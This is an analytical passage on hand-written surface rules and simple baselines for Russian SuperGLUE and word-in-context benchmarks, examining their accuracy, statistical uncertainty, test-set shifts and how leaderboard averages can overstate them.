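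The two length rules use only the premise. They could not work on SNLI, where each caption is paired with one hypothesis per label, but TERRa's premises are not balanced across labels in this way. In its training set, the median premise has 32 words in entailed pairs and 29 in the others. A longer premise may support more statements, though Iazykova and colleagues do not test this explanation.

"Only" resembles the clues in SNLI, because adding it is a quick way to make a true statement false. One premise reports that public transport fares will rise in the capital and in provincial cities, and the hypothesis says they will rise only in the capital. It is less clear why "man" should have the same effect. In Iazykova and colleagues' example, a 27-year-old man is suspected of a kidnapping and the hypothesis describes him as the victim, so the label depends on his role in the crime.

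The validation set has only 307 pairs, so most of these accuracies are rough. The full-overlap rule covers about 43 pairs, so its 65% accuracy has a standard error of 7.3 points and an interval from 51% to 79%. Even the short-premise rule, which covers 138 pairs, has a standard error of 4.2 points, so its gain could be anywhere from about zero to 15 points.

The substring rule is the extreme case. It covered about 1% of the 307 pairs, which is roughly three, but 50% accuracy is impossible with three pairs, so it must have covered two or four. For two right out of four, the Wilson interval runs from 15% to 85%. The Bayesian interval that Bowyer and colleagues recommend as an alternative, which starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely, gives the same range. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* also found the Wilson interval among the best choices for yes-or-no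 scores on small samples, but four pairs provide little information whichever formula is used. The study's printed example for this rule is one it got right, which makes the rule look more accurate than it was.

*The Russian-focused embedders' exploration* (2024) uses these 307 validation pairs as a test set in a benchmark for models that turn texts into numerical representations, because the official test labels are not public. Any accidental regularity in the pairs therefore carries over to that benchmark.

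On the official test set, the rules with the majority fallback scored 54.9%, against a majority baseline of 51.3%. The gain of 3.6 points equals about 115 of the 3,198 pairs. With the two random fallbacks, the rules scored almost the same (54.7% and 54.8%), as expected, since the length rules alone cover 90% of the pairs.

The test gain is half of what the short-premise rule alone achieved on the validation set, so some of the validation accuracy was probably luck, or the test pairs differ in some way. The total score does not show which rules still worked on the test set. Version 1.1 accepts submissions for a single task, so submitting the rules one at a time would have shown this.

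The best model at the time, an ensemble called Golden Transformer, scored 87.1%, and people scored 92.0%. The leaderboard in *Russian SuperGLUE 1.1* lists RuBERT, a Russian version of BERT, at 64.2% on TERRa, nine points above the rules, so Iazykova and colleagues are generous when they describe the rules' result there as on the same level as RuBERT and the GPT models. The rules beat two models, RuGPT3Medium (50.5%) and RuGPT3Small (48.8%), but always answering "entailed" also beat both.

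*A Family of Pretrained Transformer Language Models for Russian* (Zmitrovich, Abramov and colleagues, 2023) reports that a later model, the 1.7-billion-parameter FRED-T5-XL, scored 86.9%, far above the hand-written rules. Two much smaller models in the same study, ruELECTRA-small and ruELECTRA-medium, scored 54.0% and 54.4% after training on the task, slightly below the rules.

### RCB: lower accuracy, higher F1

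The Russian Commitment Bank (RCB) is the counterpart of the English CommitmentBank. The last sentence of each premise contains a clause introduced by a verb such as "think" or "say", often within a question, a negation or a condition. The hypothesis is usually based on that clause, and the task is to decide whether the premise commits the writer to the hypothesis. "It seemed to me that this was the local sports boss" leaves open whether he was the boss, so the label is "neutral".

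This design makes copied words a poor guide to the label, as in HANS. The whole hypothesis is a substring of the premise in 26% of validation pairs, but only 40% of these pairs are entailments. In MultiNLI, such pairs are nearly always entailments.

In the validation set, 52.7% of pairs are neutral, 33.6% entailed and 13.6% contradictory. At 40%, the substring rule therefore finds entailment more often than chance would, but "neutral" could still be right more often for the same pairs. Iazykova and colleagues do not report how often "neutral" would be right for them. The last column of the table gives an estimate, made by dividing each rule's errors between the other two labels in proportion to their overall shares.

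| Rule | Predicts | Coverage | Rule accuracy | Label's overall share | "Neutral" on the same pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis is a substring of the premise | entailment | 26% | 40% | 33.6% | about 48% |
| Lemma overlap of 75% | entailment | 5% | 45% | 33.6% | about 44% |
| "Admit" occurs | entailment | 6% | 36% | 33.6% | about 51% |
| "Suspect", "say", "think" or a similar verb occurs | neutral | 6% | 36% | 52.7% | 36% |
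| Hypothesis over 5 words | contradiction | 41% | 23% | 13.6% | about 47% |
| Hypothesis of 5 to 7 words | neutral | 34% | 70% | 52.7% | 70% |
| Premise over 30 words | entailment | 35% | 39% | 33.6% | about 48% |

The contradiction rule covers about 90 of the 220 validation pairs and gets 21 right. Only 30 pairs in the set are contradictions, so the rule finds 70% of them while covering 41% of the set, which is clearly better than chance. But "neutral" would probably be right on about 42 of the 90 pairs, twice as many, so using the rule on all 90 instead would lower accuracy on the full set by nearly ten points. Even without that estimate, the 69 pairs the rule gets wrong must be neutral or entailed, so one of those two labels would be right on at least 35 pairs.

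The study also describes the rule inconsistently. Its table predicts contradiction for hypotheses of *more* than five words, but its text links contradiction to hypotheses of *fewer* than five words and gives a median of four. One is presumably a misprint. The table's version also overlaps with the next rule for hypotheses of six or seven words, so the result depends on which rule is applied first. The calculation above holds for either version because it uses only the published coverage and accuracy.

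None of the rules that give an answer other than "neutral" is clearly more accurate than answering "neutral". The closest is the 75% overlap rule, which gets five of its 11 pairs right. As one would expect, the full set of rules lowered accuracy on the test set, from 48.4% for always answering "neutral" to 43.8%, a loss of 20 pairs out of 438.

The other official measure rose from 0.217 to 0.400. Average F1 combines precision (the share of pairs given a label that really have it) and recall (the share of pairs with a label that receive it). For each label,

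F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and the average gives all three labels equal weight, however rare they are. Always answering "neutral" has a precision of 0.484 and a recall of 1 for that label, so its F1 is 0.652. The F1 for each of the other labels is zero, and 0.652 / 3 is 0.217. A program that never predicts "contradiction" loses a third of the possible score, although only about one pair in seven in the validation set has that label. The contradiction rule is poor for accuracy but useful for F1.

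Much of the rise in F1 required no information about the pairs at all, as the random baselines demonstrate.

| Entry | Average F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always "neutral" | 0.217 | 48.4% |
| Random, equal chances | 0.332 | 34.7% |
| Random, weighted by label shares | 0.319 | 37.4% |
| Rules with majority fallback | 0.400 | 43.8% |
| RuBERT conversational | 0.452 | 48.4% |
| Golden Transformer | 0.406 | 54.6% |
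| People | 0.680 | 70.2% |

Guessing each label with equal probability raises F1 by 0.115 over the majority baseline, nearly two thirds of the rise that the rules achieved. The rules beat random guessing on both accuracy and F1, so they have some value, but comparing their F1 only with the majority baseline greatly exaggerates it. Russian SuperGLUE averages the two measures into a task score, on which the rules gain almost seven points over always answering "neutral" (0.351 to 0.419) despite getting fewer pairs right.

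The ranking also depends on the measure. Ranked with the nine language models on the leaderboard, the rules come fourth on F1 and ninth on accuracy. Iazykova and colleagues put the gap to the best result at about 5%, which is true only of F1. The gap in accuracy is almost 11 points, and different systems have the best F1 and the best accuracy. Golden Transformer was the only model to beat the constant answer on accuracy.

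Two years later, FRED-T5-XL reached an F1 of 0.511, but its accuracy was no higher than Golden Transformer's 54.6%. Disputable labels may be part of the reason. In one pair labeled "entailment", "he said" that the stations were almost ready. In another pair, from the dataset's Hugging Face page and labeled "neutral", somebody "was told" that the local restaurant cooks well. Both premises report what another person said, and it is hard to tell from the wording why the labels differ.

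People also seem to find the labels hard to predict. MERA, a later Russian benchmark, reuses RCB, and its *RCB* task description reports human accuracy of 58.7%, with three people judging each pair. This is more than 11 points below the 2020 figure. If the newer estimate is more accurate, only ten points separate the constant answer from human performance, and the rules' loss of 4.6 points is large relative to that gap.

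### LiDiRus: rules without a validation set

LiDiRus is a Russian translation of SuperGLUE's diagnostic test, which is meant for analysing errors. In many of its pairs, the two sentences differ by only a word or two, such as "The cat sat on the mat" and "The cat did not sit on the mat". In 58.4% of its 1,104 pairs, the first sentence does not entail the second.

| Rule | Predicts | Coverage | Rule accuracy |
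|---|---|---|---|
| Lengths differ by more than 10 words | not entailed | 24.3% | 65.2% |
| Sentences differ by two commas | not entailed | 27.3% | 64.1% |
| Sentences differ by two words | not entailed | 16% | 66.6% |
| "And", "not", "that", "never", "at all" or "this" in only one sentence | not entailed | 29.3% | 66.3% |
| Lemma overlap of 100% | entailed | 4% | 64.4% |
| "In order to", "will", "from" or "he" in both sentences | entailed | 11.6% | 57% |

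Iazykova and colleagues label these figures as validation-set results, but LiDiRus has no validation set. They say they used TERRa's training and validation pairs to set the fallbacks, but not where they found or measured the rules. The front page of their code repository, Iazykova's *Hack RussianSuperGlue*, describes a notebook for each dataset but does not include this information.

The figures cannot come from TERRa's 307 validation pairs, because no whole number of pairs gives 24.3% or 11.6%. For example, 74 pairs are 24.1% of the set and 75 are 24.4%. The first rule's coverage of 24.3% also seems not to fit TERRa. That rule applies when the lengths differ by more than ten words. At least 45% of TERRa's validation premises have more than 32 words, while the hypotheses in the published examples have fewer than ten, so the rule should cover far more than 24.3% of the pairs.

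The rules most likely came from LiDiRus itself. Its labels were available, since Iazykova and colleagues report how often each occurs, and the sample item on the Hugging Face page shows a real label where the other hidden test sets have a placeholder. If they did find the rules on these pairs, the official score measures how well the rules fit the data they were drawn from, and is only weak evidence of how well they would work on new pairs.

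The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every answer is right, −1 if every answer is wrong, and about 0 for uninformed guessing:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP and TN are the numbers of pairs correctly labelled "entailed" and "not entailed", and FP and FN are the numbers wrongly labelled "entailed" and "not entailed". By convention, a system that gives every pair the same label scores 0, even if it is right more than half the time.

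A rule can therefore raise the correlation while leaving accuracy below that of a constant answer, as with F1 on RCB. One example is a program that uses only the fourth rule, about "not" and similar words, and answers "entailed" when that rule doesn't apply. If the published figures do describe LiDiRus, the program labels about 324 pairs "not entailed", 215 of them correctly, and the other 780 "entailed", 350 of them correctly. Its correlation is 0.10, but its accuracy is 51%, seven points lower than always answering "not entailed".

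The majority fallback here was "entailed", which is slightly more common in TERRa but is the rarer label in LiDiRus. The full set of rules scored 0.147 with this fallback, 0.149 with the equal-chance fallback and 0.182 with the weighted one. The weighted fallback chooses between the labels at random in TERRa's proportions, 51 to 49, which makes it almost the same as the equal-chance fallback. The difference between 0.149 and 0.182 is therefore almost certainly luck.

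The best of the nine language models, RuGPT3Large, scored 0.231, and people scored 0.626. Five of the nine scored below 0.147, including Golden Transformer, which scored 0.0, the same as giving a constant answer. The standard error of a correlation this low on 1,104 pairs is about 0.03, so the rules' best score is not clearly below RuGPT3Large's. But the comparison probably favors the rules, because they may have been derived from the same pairs they were scored on, while the model was tested on pairs that were presumably new to it. By 2023 FRED-T5-XL had reached 0.465, about twice RuGPT3Large's score.

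## Same word form and length difference in word-sense tests

In word sense disambiguation, a program reads a sentence and picks the sense of one word from a list, usually taken from WordNet, a large English lexical database. The oldest simple rule for word senses, which comes from this task, ignores the sentence and always picks the word's most frequent sense. Developers usually count sense frequencies in SemCor, a collection of texts with hand-marked senses.

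A rule that always picks a word's most common sense, without looking at the sentence, works well because people use most words mainly in one sense. The rule is right about 65% of the time on a benchmark that Alessandro Raganato and colleagues built in 2017 by combining five English test sets. Trained systems did not pass 80% on it until 2020. A system that scores 75% is therefore only about ten points better than the rule.

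In the word-in-context task, a rule that gives a word the same sense in every sentence always answers "same". Its score depends on how the developers choose the sentence pairs. If a word has two senses and 90% of its uses have the first, the rule is right on 82% of randomly chosen pairs (0.9² + 0.1²). If half the pairs are "same" and half "different", it scores 50%.

### The English dataset and its baselines

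Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados gave the English word-in-context dataset this 50-50 balance in its training, validation and test sets. Every target word is a noun or a verb, and the sentences are usage examples from WordNet, Wiktionary and VerbNet, a database of verbs. Dictionary editors choose such examples to make the differences between senses clear.

However, WordNet's sense distinctions are often very fine. It lists more than 40 senses of the verb "run", with separate entries for "move fast" and "travel rapidly". Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados removed pairs whose senses are neighbours in WordNet's network or share one of its 44 broad categories. On the remaining pairs, four people scored between 79% and 82%, with an average of 80%.

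The table shows how several methods did on the test set.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0% |
| Sentence LSTM | 53.1% |
| Sentence bag-of-words | 58.7% |
| Context2vec | 59.3% |
| BERT-large | 65.5% |
| People | 80.0% |

The bag-of-words method represents each word by the same list of numbers wherever it occurs. It averages these lists over each sentence and labels the pair "same" if the two averages are similar enough. The target word contributes the same numbers to both sentences, so the method mostly measures whether the sentences are about similar things. The numbers reflect meaning, so this is not strictly a surface rule, but the method does not identify the sense of the target word.

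Its 58.7% has a standard error of 1.3 points, so similarity of topic is a real clue, but it is unreliable. For example, "There's a lot of trash on the bed of the river" and "I keep a glass of water next to my bed when I sleep" both involve water but use "bed" in different senses.

The sentence LSTM, a small neural network that processes the two sentences in order, did worse than the bag of words, probably because it was trained on only 5,428 pairs. Context2vec represents only the words around the target, yet it scored higher than ELMo (57.7%), which also includes the target.

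BERT-large scored 65.5% when the only training on the task was choosing a similarity threshold. A classifier trained on BERT's representations scored 57.4%. When Wang and colleagues trained all of BERT-large on the task for SuperGLUE, it reached 69.6%. That is about 20 points above guessing, compared with almost nine for the bag of words.

### Three rules for the Russian version

RUSSE is the word-in-context task of Russian SuperGLUE. Shavrina and colleagues built it by converting an older Russian disambiguation dataset into pairs of sentences. It has 19,845 training pairs and 8,508 validation pairs, which makes it much larger than the English dataset.

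Iazykova and colleagues searched these pairs for regularities with the same method they used on the entailment tests, and found three rules. The pair counts below are calculated from the published coverage.

| Rule | Predicts | Coverage | Pairs | Rule accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target word has the same form in both sentences | same | 14% | about 1,190 | 58% |
| More than 10% of the words are shared | same | 4% | about 340 | 50% |
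| Sentence lengths differ by more than 6 words | different | 49% | about 4,170 | 65% |

None of the rules covers the example that Iazykova and colleagues print, so the fallback has to label it. The target word is *dorozhka*, which can mean a strip of carpet or a little road. In the first sentence, carpets muffle the sound of steps, and in the second, two friends have a drink before a journey. The word appears as *dorozhki* in the first and *dorozhku* in the second. The sentences share no words and are five and eight words long.

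Iazykova and colleagues do not explain why word form or length should be related to sense, so the reasons given here are conjecture. Some senses occur mainly in certain forms. Russian *luk* means "onion" or "bow", but as a vegetable it is normally a mass noun without a plural, so two sentences with the plural *luki* are probably both about bows. Set phrases could also link form to sense, because they fix both. The overlap rule may partly repeat the form rule, because in two very short sentences a target word with the same form can alone make up more than 10% of the words.

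The length rule may work because sentences of very different lengths come from different kinds of text. A short dictionary-style example and a long sentence from a news article may tend to use a word in different senses. But this explanation is needed only if the rule's 65% is higher than the base rate of "different".

### Which label is more common?

Iazykova and colleagues do not give that base rate or say which label is more common, but their baseline scores allow an estimate. Always giving the label that is more common in the training and validation data scored 58.7% on the test set. Guessing the two labels at random, in the same proportions as in those data, scored 52.8%. If q is the share of the more common label in the training and validation data, then

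0.587q + 0.413(1 − q) = 0.528

and q is about 0.66. Luck in the random guesses could move this estimate by about four points in either direction.

The more common label is almost certainly "different". The length rule covers 49% of the validation pairs and is right on 65% of them, so about 32% of all validation pairs are "different" pairs that the rule labels correctly. If "same" were the label with the 66% share, only 34% of all pairs would be "different", and nearly all of those would have sentences of very unequal length. A program could then score about 81% on the validation set just by comparing lengths. Iazykova and colleagues would very likely have reported such a strong result, but they describe the rule only as 65% accurate.

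If about 66% of the validation pairs are "different", the length rule's 65% accuracy is no better than the base rate. Pairs with very unequal lengths would then be "different" about as often as other pairs, so there would be no link between length and sense to explain. In any case, the rule does not improve on a fallback that always predicts the majority label.

Answering "same" would be right on only about 34% of all pairs, but it is right on 58% of the pairs in which the word form matches. By the gain formula, the form rule adds 0.14 × (0.58 − 0.42), or 2.2 points. The pairs covered by the overlap rule are also "same" more often than usual, but that rule adds nothing because it is right on only 50% of them.

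### The rules on the test set

The official test set has 18,892 pairs. Iazykova and colleagues submitted their rules with each of the three fallbacks.

| Fallback | Fallback alone | With rules | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 58.7% | 59.5% | +0.8 |
| Random, equal chances | 50.1% | 49.7% | −0.4 |
| Random, weighted by label shares | 52.8% | 54.3% | +1.5 |

With the majority fallback, the rules got about 150 more pairs right. The length rule cannot have contributed, so the gain must come from the rules that predict "same". If the form rule also covered 14% of the test pairs, a gain of 0.8 points means it was right on about 53% of them. That is still better than the 41% share of "same" in the test set, but its advantage over the base rate has fallen from about 24 points to 12.

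When the remaining pairs are guessed at random with equal chance, the rules seem not to help at all, which is harder to explain. On the validation set, the length rule with this fallback would score 0.49 × 0.65 + 0.51 × 0.50, or about 57%. The test score was more than seven points lower. On a test of this size, the standard error of a score near 50% is less than 0.4 points, so chance does not plausibly explain the gap.

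Part of the drop comes from the labels, because the share of pairs labelled "different" fell from about 66% in the older data to 58.7% in the test set. A length rule that carried no information would be right on 58.7% of its pairs, and total accuracy would be about 54%. The remaining four or five points of the drop must come from a change in the pairs that the rules cover.

One can estimate this change by assuming that the rules covered half of the test pairs:

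1. Random guessing on the uncovered half contributes 25 points to the score of 49.7%. The rules therefore contributed 24.7 points, so they were right on about 49% of the covered pairs.
2. With the majority fallback, the total was 59.5%. Subtracting the same 24.7 points leaves 34.8 points from the uncovered half, so "different" was right on about 70% of the uncovered pairs.
3. "Different" is right on 58.7% of all test pairs. It was therefore right on only about 48% of the covered pairs.

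The length rule covers most of the pairs that any rule covers, so pairs with a large difference in length seem to have been labelled "same" more often than usual in the test set. In the validation set, a large difference in length had no clear relation to the label. Assuming a different coverage barely changes the estimate of 49%, but the calculation requires that all the submissions used the same rules. They may not have, since the score with the weighted fallback is about 1.5 points higher than the score calculated from these figures.

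As on TERRa, RuBERT was well ahead of the rules, scoring about 73%, more than 13 points higher. The rules beat three leaderboard entries, RuGPT3XL (56.5%), RuGPT3Small (57.0%) and the organisers' word-frequency baseline (57.0%), but a program that always answers "different" also beats them.

### A test set from a different source

The transfer probably failed because the test pairs came from a different source. This is an inference, since Iazykova and colleagues do not discuss it. They used version 1.1 of the benchmark, for which the organisers had replaced the RUSSE test set. According to *Russian SuperGLUE 1.1*, the multilingual model mBART had reached almost 99% on the old set, where people scored about 75%. The organisers suspected that the test answers had leaked, because they had made the old set from data that were already public.

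For the new set, they dropped rare and outdated target words, collected sentences from 2020 on Wikinews and the Russian news site Lenta.ru, and checked and labelled the word senses by hand. The training and validation sets are the same size in both versions of the benchmark, so they probably still consist of the older material. If so, Iazykova and colleagues found their rules in one kind of text and tested them on another. News sentences may well differ in typical length, which would change which pairs the length rule covers.

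Trained models also did much worse on the new set. The old scores are those of Shavrina and colleagues.

| | Old test set | New test set |
|---|---|---|
| RuBERT | 89.4% | 72.6% |
| Multilingual BERT | 84.0% | 69.0% |
| Word-frequency baseline | 66.0% | 57.0% |
| People | 74.7% | 80.5% |

RuBERT went from almost 15 points above the human score to eight points below it. This could be because the newer pairs no longer leak the answer, or because the source changed and RuBERT had learned patterns from the older pairs that do not hold in the news. The scores are consistent with both explanations. The word-frequency baseline, a simple classifier trained on the older pairs, also fell, by nine points. Its old score of 66% matches the estimated share of "different" in the older data, so it may never have learned much more than the majority label.

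People improved by almost six points. The new pairs are therefore probably clearer, and the models' lower scores do not come from vaguer questions.

Randomly splitting one collection into validation and test sets would not have exposed the length rule this way. But a rule that fails on the new set could still have raised scores on the old one, so the result does not rule out that models did well there by using the rule.

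### Models that see only the word or only the context

Hand-written rules test only the clues that somebody thought of. A more general method is to hide part of the input and train a model on what remains, as with hypothesis-only baselines. Liu, McCarthy and Korhonen (2021), in *Measuring Context-Word Biases in Lexical Semantic Datasets*, did this with BERT on several word-sense datasets. One version of the model saw only the target words, and another saw the sentences with the target words masked. They compared each version with a model that saw everything:

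bias = (score on partial input − score with no input) / (score on full input − score with no input)

The score with no input comes from a model that can learn only how common each label is. A bias of 0 means the partial input is useless, and a bias of 1 means the hidden part adds nothing.

On the English word-in-context dataset, BERT scored 65% from the context alone. On the validation set, its context bias averaged 1.055 over three runs, which means it did slightly better without the target word than with it. One pair is "Google represents a new breed of entrepreneurs" and "The breed of tulip". BERT gave the recorded label, "different", both with and without "breed" masked.

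When the word form is the same, only the context differs between the sentences, so context has to matter in this task. But the target word still determines which differences in context indicate a different sense. A person who saw the masked "breed" pair guessed that the word was "type" and answered "same", which is right for "type". When Liu and colleagues put "type" into both sentences, BERT still answered "different".

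Liu and colleagues tested 11 cases in which a person's guess changed the correct label, and BERT kept its original answer in seven. The sample is small, so the Wilson interval for that proportion runs from 35% to 85%. It was also selected to include only pairs where BERT had matched the recorded label and the person had not.

Liu and colleagues note that people scored 61% from the context alone, below BERT's 65%. But two annotators judged only about 150 different pairs between them, so the human score has a standard error of four points, and people and BERT may be equally good. Liu and colleagues also mention that BERT may simply be better than people at using partial sentences, because it learned language by predicting masked words.

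The target word alone was informative too, with a bias of 0.473, even though the two sentences always contain the same word. The dataset balances the labels overall but not for each word, so a trained model can learn that pairs with a certain word are usually "same". The word-only input also appears to keep differences in form, such as "breed" and "breeds", which would let BERT learn the same-form rule. Liu and colleagues did not test how much each clue contributes.

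The effect is strongest in the German part of XL-WiC, which extends the word-in-context task to 12 more languages. BERT's word bias there was 0.903. On average, 87% of the training pairs with a given word have the same label, so a program can do well by predicting each word's most common training label. This is a version of the most-frequent-sense rule, which also doesn't use the sentences.

Newer results fit this explanation. In *Multilinguality Does not Make Sense* (2025), a LLaMA model trained on German pairs scored 80.0% on the German test, while one trained on English pairs scored 60.3%. The gap was only six points on the English test, which comes from a different word-in-context dataset, MCL-WiC. There, English training gave 85.0% and German training 78.9%. Words remembered from the German training set could explain part of the larger gap on the German test, but so could better knowledge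 of German.

AM²iCo, which pairs English sentences with sentences in another language, is harder to solve using only part of the input. It includes items designed so that models that use only the context will fail. The table shows accuracy on the English-Chinese pairs.

| Input | People | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Context only | 69.0% | 66.0% |
| Target words only | 68.5% | 61.0% |
| Both | 87.9% | 71.0% |

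Given only the context, BERT came within three points of human accuracy. Adding the target words raised people's accuracy by 19 points but BERT's by only five. BERT's weakness was therefore in combining the word with its context, the skill these tests are meant to measure.

### Language models in 2025 and 2026

In *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?*, Meconi, Stirpe and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 match specialised disambiguation systems at choosing a word's sense from a list. When models instead explained a word's contextual meaning in their own words, up to 98% of the explanations were right.

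The word-in-context task has been harder for large language models. Early ones such as GPT-3 scored close to chance when they had only instructions and examples. By 2025, training on the task gave good results in several languages. In *Multilinguality Does not Make Sense*, the LLaMA model trained on several languages at once scored 85.6% on English and 78.1% on Russian in MCL-WiC. The Russian score can't be compared with scores on RUSSE because the two tests use different pairs.

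To test models without such training, Zhou and colleagues avoided the original dataset, which has been public for years and may be in the models' training text. They built one new set with fine sense distinctions and another with coarse ones, such as "apple" the fruit and Apple the company. The coarse set has 20 target words and balances the labels for each word ("Java" has 412 pairs with each label), so a program can't improve its score by learning which label usually goes with a word.

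The table shows results for the two best of the six open models and the average of all six. The models explained their reasoning before answering.

| Model | Coarse, no sense list | Coarse, sense list | Fine, no sense list | Fine, sense list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 85.9% | 95.3% | 71.1% | 79.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 70B | 89.3% | 96.1% | 75.2% | 77.4% |
| Average of six models | 78.5% | 84.9% | 66.8% | 71.4% |

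The best scores on the coarse set are too high for a weak clue, such as word form or length, to explain. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether their sets contain such clues, so these could still have smaller effects on scores, especially for the models that score 60% to 70%.

The models did strongly prefer one label. Without a sense list or an explanation, they answered "different" on 69% of the coarse pairs, although only half of them are. They were right on 94% of the "different" pairs and 56% of the "same" pairs, for an average accuracy of 75%. If 66% of the pairs were "different", as in the older RUSSE data, the same behaviour would score 81%, even though the models would be no better at telling senses apart. Scores on balanced and unbalanced word-in-context tests are therefore not directly comparable.

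Zhou and colleagues suggest that the models make finer distinctions than the labels reflect. In one pair, a model treated "club" as a social or sporting association in one sentence and as a decision-making body in the other, but the pair is labeled as the same sense. Even with a sense list, some small models had trouble comparing the two uses. Mistral 7B scored 61.5% on the coarse set, but 82.3% when it picked a sense for each sentence separately and a program compared the two choices.

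Some of the answers recorded as errors may be correct. Annotators reviewed 140 answers from the fine set that disagreed with the label, and judged the model to be right in 76 of them. They had labelled each pair before seeing the model's answer, but they judged the answer after reading the model's explanation, which may have swayed them. The 76 cases also can't simply be added to the models' scores, because nobody reviewed the answers that agreed with the labels, and some of those labels may be wrong too.

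## What rule scores say about a leaderboard: Russian SuperGLUE

Russian SuperGLUE ranks systems by their unweighted average score over nine tasks. A task with two measures is scored by their mean. In 2021 the hand-written rules of Iazykova and colleagues, which fell back on the majority label when no rule applied, averaged 0.468. Always choosing the majority label averaged 0.374. The best system, the ensemble Golden Transformer, reached 0.679, and people reached 0.811. RuGPT3Medium, a language model with 355 million parameters, also averaged 0.468, the same as the rules, and RuGPT3Small averaged 0.438.

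Iazykova and colleagues call the rules' average score "very competitive". It is about a fifth of the way from the majority baseline to the human score, while Golden Transformer's is 70% of the way.

### Where the 0.094 came from

The rules gained 0.094 over the majority baseline. Each task contributes a ninth of its own gain to that figure.

| Task | What the program does | Majority | Rules | Added to the average |
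|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSeRC | marks answers to questions about a text | 0.000 | 0.454 | +0.050 |
| LiDiRus | judges entailment (diagnostic set) | 0.000 | 0.147 | +0.016 |
| DaNetQA | answers yes-or-no questions about a text | 0.503 | 0.642 | +0.015 |
| RCB | judges entailment (three labels) | 0.351 | 0.419 | +0.008 |
| TERRa | judges entailment (two labels) | 0.513 | 0.549 | +0.004 |
| RuCoS | fills in a missing name | 0.249 | 0.259 | +0.001 |
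| RUSSE | compares word senses | 0.587 | 0.595 | +0.001 |
| RWSD | resolves a pronoun | 0.669 | 0.669 | 0 |
| PARus | picks a cause or an effect | 0.498 | 0.478 | −0.002 |
| Average | | 0.374 | 0.468 | +0.094 |

TERRa and RUSSE together add only 0.005. More than half of the gain comes from MuSeRC, and most of that has little to do with how good the rules are.

Each MuSeRC question comes with several candidate answers, and a program marks each as right or wrong. The program is scored on F1 for finding the right answers and on exact match, the share of questions on which every mark is correct. Since 56% of the candidates in the validation set are wrong, the majority baseline marks every candidate as wrong. It never finds a right answer, so both scores are zero by definition.

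Marking every candidate answer as right does much better than marking every one as wrong. If 44% of the test candidates are right too, it gives a precision of 0.44 and a recall of 1, so F1 is about 0.61. Even with an exact match of zero, the MuSeRC score would be about 0.31. This change alone would raise the baseline's average from 0.374 to about 0.408 and cut the rules' gain from 0.094 to about 0.06.

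The MuSeRC rules got 23.7% of the questions entirely correct, compared with 7.8% for random guessing. A candidate answer that shares no lemma with the text is wrong 89% of the time, and one that shares more than six is right 74% of the time. But Golden Transformer's average is well above the rules', and the best exact-match score on the leaderboard was 81.9%, so the rules explain little of the top score.

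The constant answer also scores zero by definition on LiDiRus, and the rules for that task may have come from its test pairs. The seven tasks other than these two add only 0.027.

DaNetQA is the strongest case for the rules. They predict the answer mostly from how the question begins, for example "no" for questions that start with "is it true". This raised accuracy from 50.3% to 64.2%, or about 112 more correct answers on the 805 test questions. Of the nine language models on the leaderboard, only mT5 Large (65.7%) and Golden Transformer did better than the rules, although RuBERT and RuGPT3Medium were less than one percentage point behind them.

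However, the published details of these rules contain an error. Five of the rules depend on the question's first words, so no question can trigger more than one of them, yet their coverage adds up to 115%. One of the five, which answers "no" to questions beginning "does it belong to", reportedly covers 37% of the validation set and is always right. That rule alone would raise accuracy by 37 points over always answering "yes", far more than all the rules together gained on the test. One guess is that a misplaced decimal point turned 3.7% into 37%, which would explain both problems.

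### The same average from different answers

RuGPT3Medium and the rules also differ widely on individual tasks, despite their tied overall scores. The model scored 59.8% on PARus, 12 points above the rules. With 500 test items, the standard error of each score is about 2.2 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. RuGPT3Medium therefore had some ability to choose a plausible cause or effect, which the rules lack. It also scored nearly five points higher on RUSSE.

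The rules beat RuGPT3Medium by 0.137 on LiDiRus and by 4.4 points on TERRa, which made up for their lower scores on other tasks. Without LiDiRus, which is only a diagnostic set, RuGPT3Medium has the higher average, at 0.525 against 0.508 for the rules.

Golden Transformer, the best system overall with a score of 0.679, was just as uneven. It scored 87.1% on TERRa but zero on LiDiRus. HyperAI, a website that collects leaderboard results, lists its RUSSE score as 58.7%, exactly the score of the constant answer. It was apparently no better than a constant answer on LiDiRus or RUSSE, and on a third task it was worse.

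### Always answering "false"

That third task is RWSD, the Russian version of the Winograd Schema Challenge. Each item has a sentence, a pronoun in it and a noun, and the program answers "true" if the pronoun refers to the noun and "false" if it doesn't. In one pair of sentences, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large in the first sentence and too small in the second. If the noun is "suitcase", the answer is "false" for the first sentence and "true" for the second. The two sentences differ in one word, so their length, word order and shared words don't help the program choose the right answer.

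Iazykova and colleagues found no rule that improved on always answering "false", the majority label. That answer is correct for 51% of the training set and 55% of the validation set, but 66.9% of the test set (103 of 154 items).

Six of the nine language models had exactly the same score. The other three scored lower, with RuGPT3XL at 64.9%, RuGPT3Large at 63.6% and Golden Transformer at 54.5%. People scored 84.0%.

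Nearly all of the six systems with 103 correct answers must have given the constant answer. A system with an expected accuracy of 67% has only about a 7% chance of getting exactly 103 items right, so it is extremely unlikely that six unrelated systems would all do so without giving the constant answer.

Equal scores are therefore good evidence of equal answers here, but they don't show whether the constant label came from the model or its developers. A model that learns nothing useful from its training data may give every item the same label. Developers may also replace a model's answers with the majority label because it scores better. Iazykova and colleagues mention both possibilities.

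At least some later entries were of the second kind. In 2023, Zmitrovich and colleagues reported RWSD results for 22 models, 21 of which scored 66.9%. They explain in a note to their list of task formats that they submitted the majority baseline for their own models because the task was so complex. The leaderboard score for their best model, FRED-T5-XL, therefore includes an RWSD result that did not come from the model's own answers. HyperAI's *Common Sense Reasoning On Rwsd* lists one later system at 67.5%, one more correct answer than the majority baseline.

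Submitting a constant answer could also raise a system's overall average. Golden Transformer's would have risen from 0.679 to about 0.693 if it had answered "false" to every pronoun question. Its lower score on those questions doesn't show that it was worse at resolving pronouns than the six tied systems, because a constant answer involves no attempt to resolve them. Golden Transformer's 54.5% is itself only about one standard error above the 50% expected from a coin toss.

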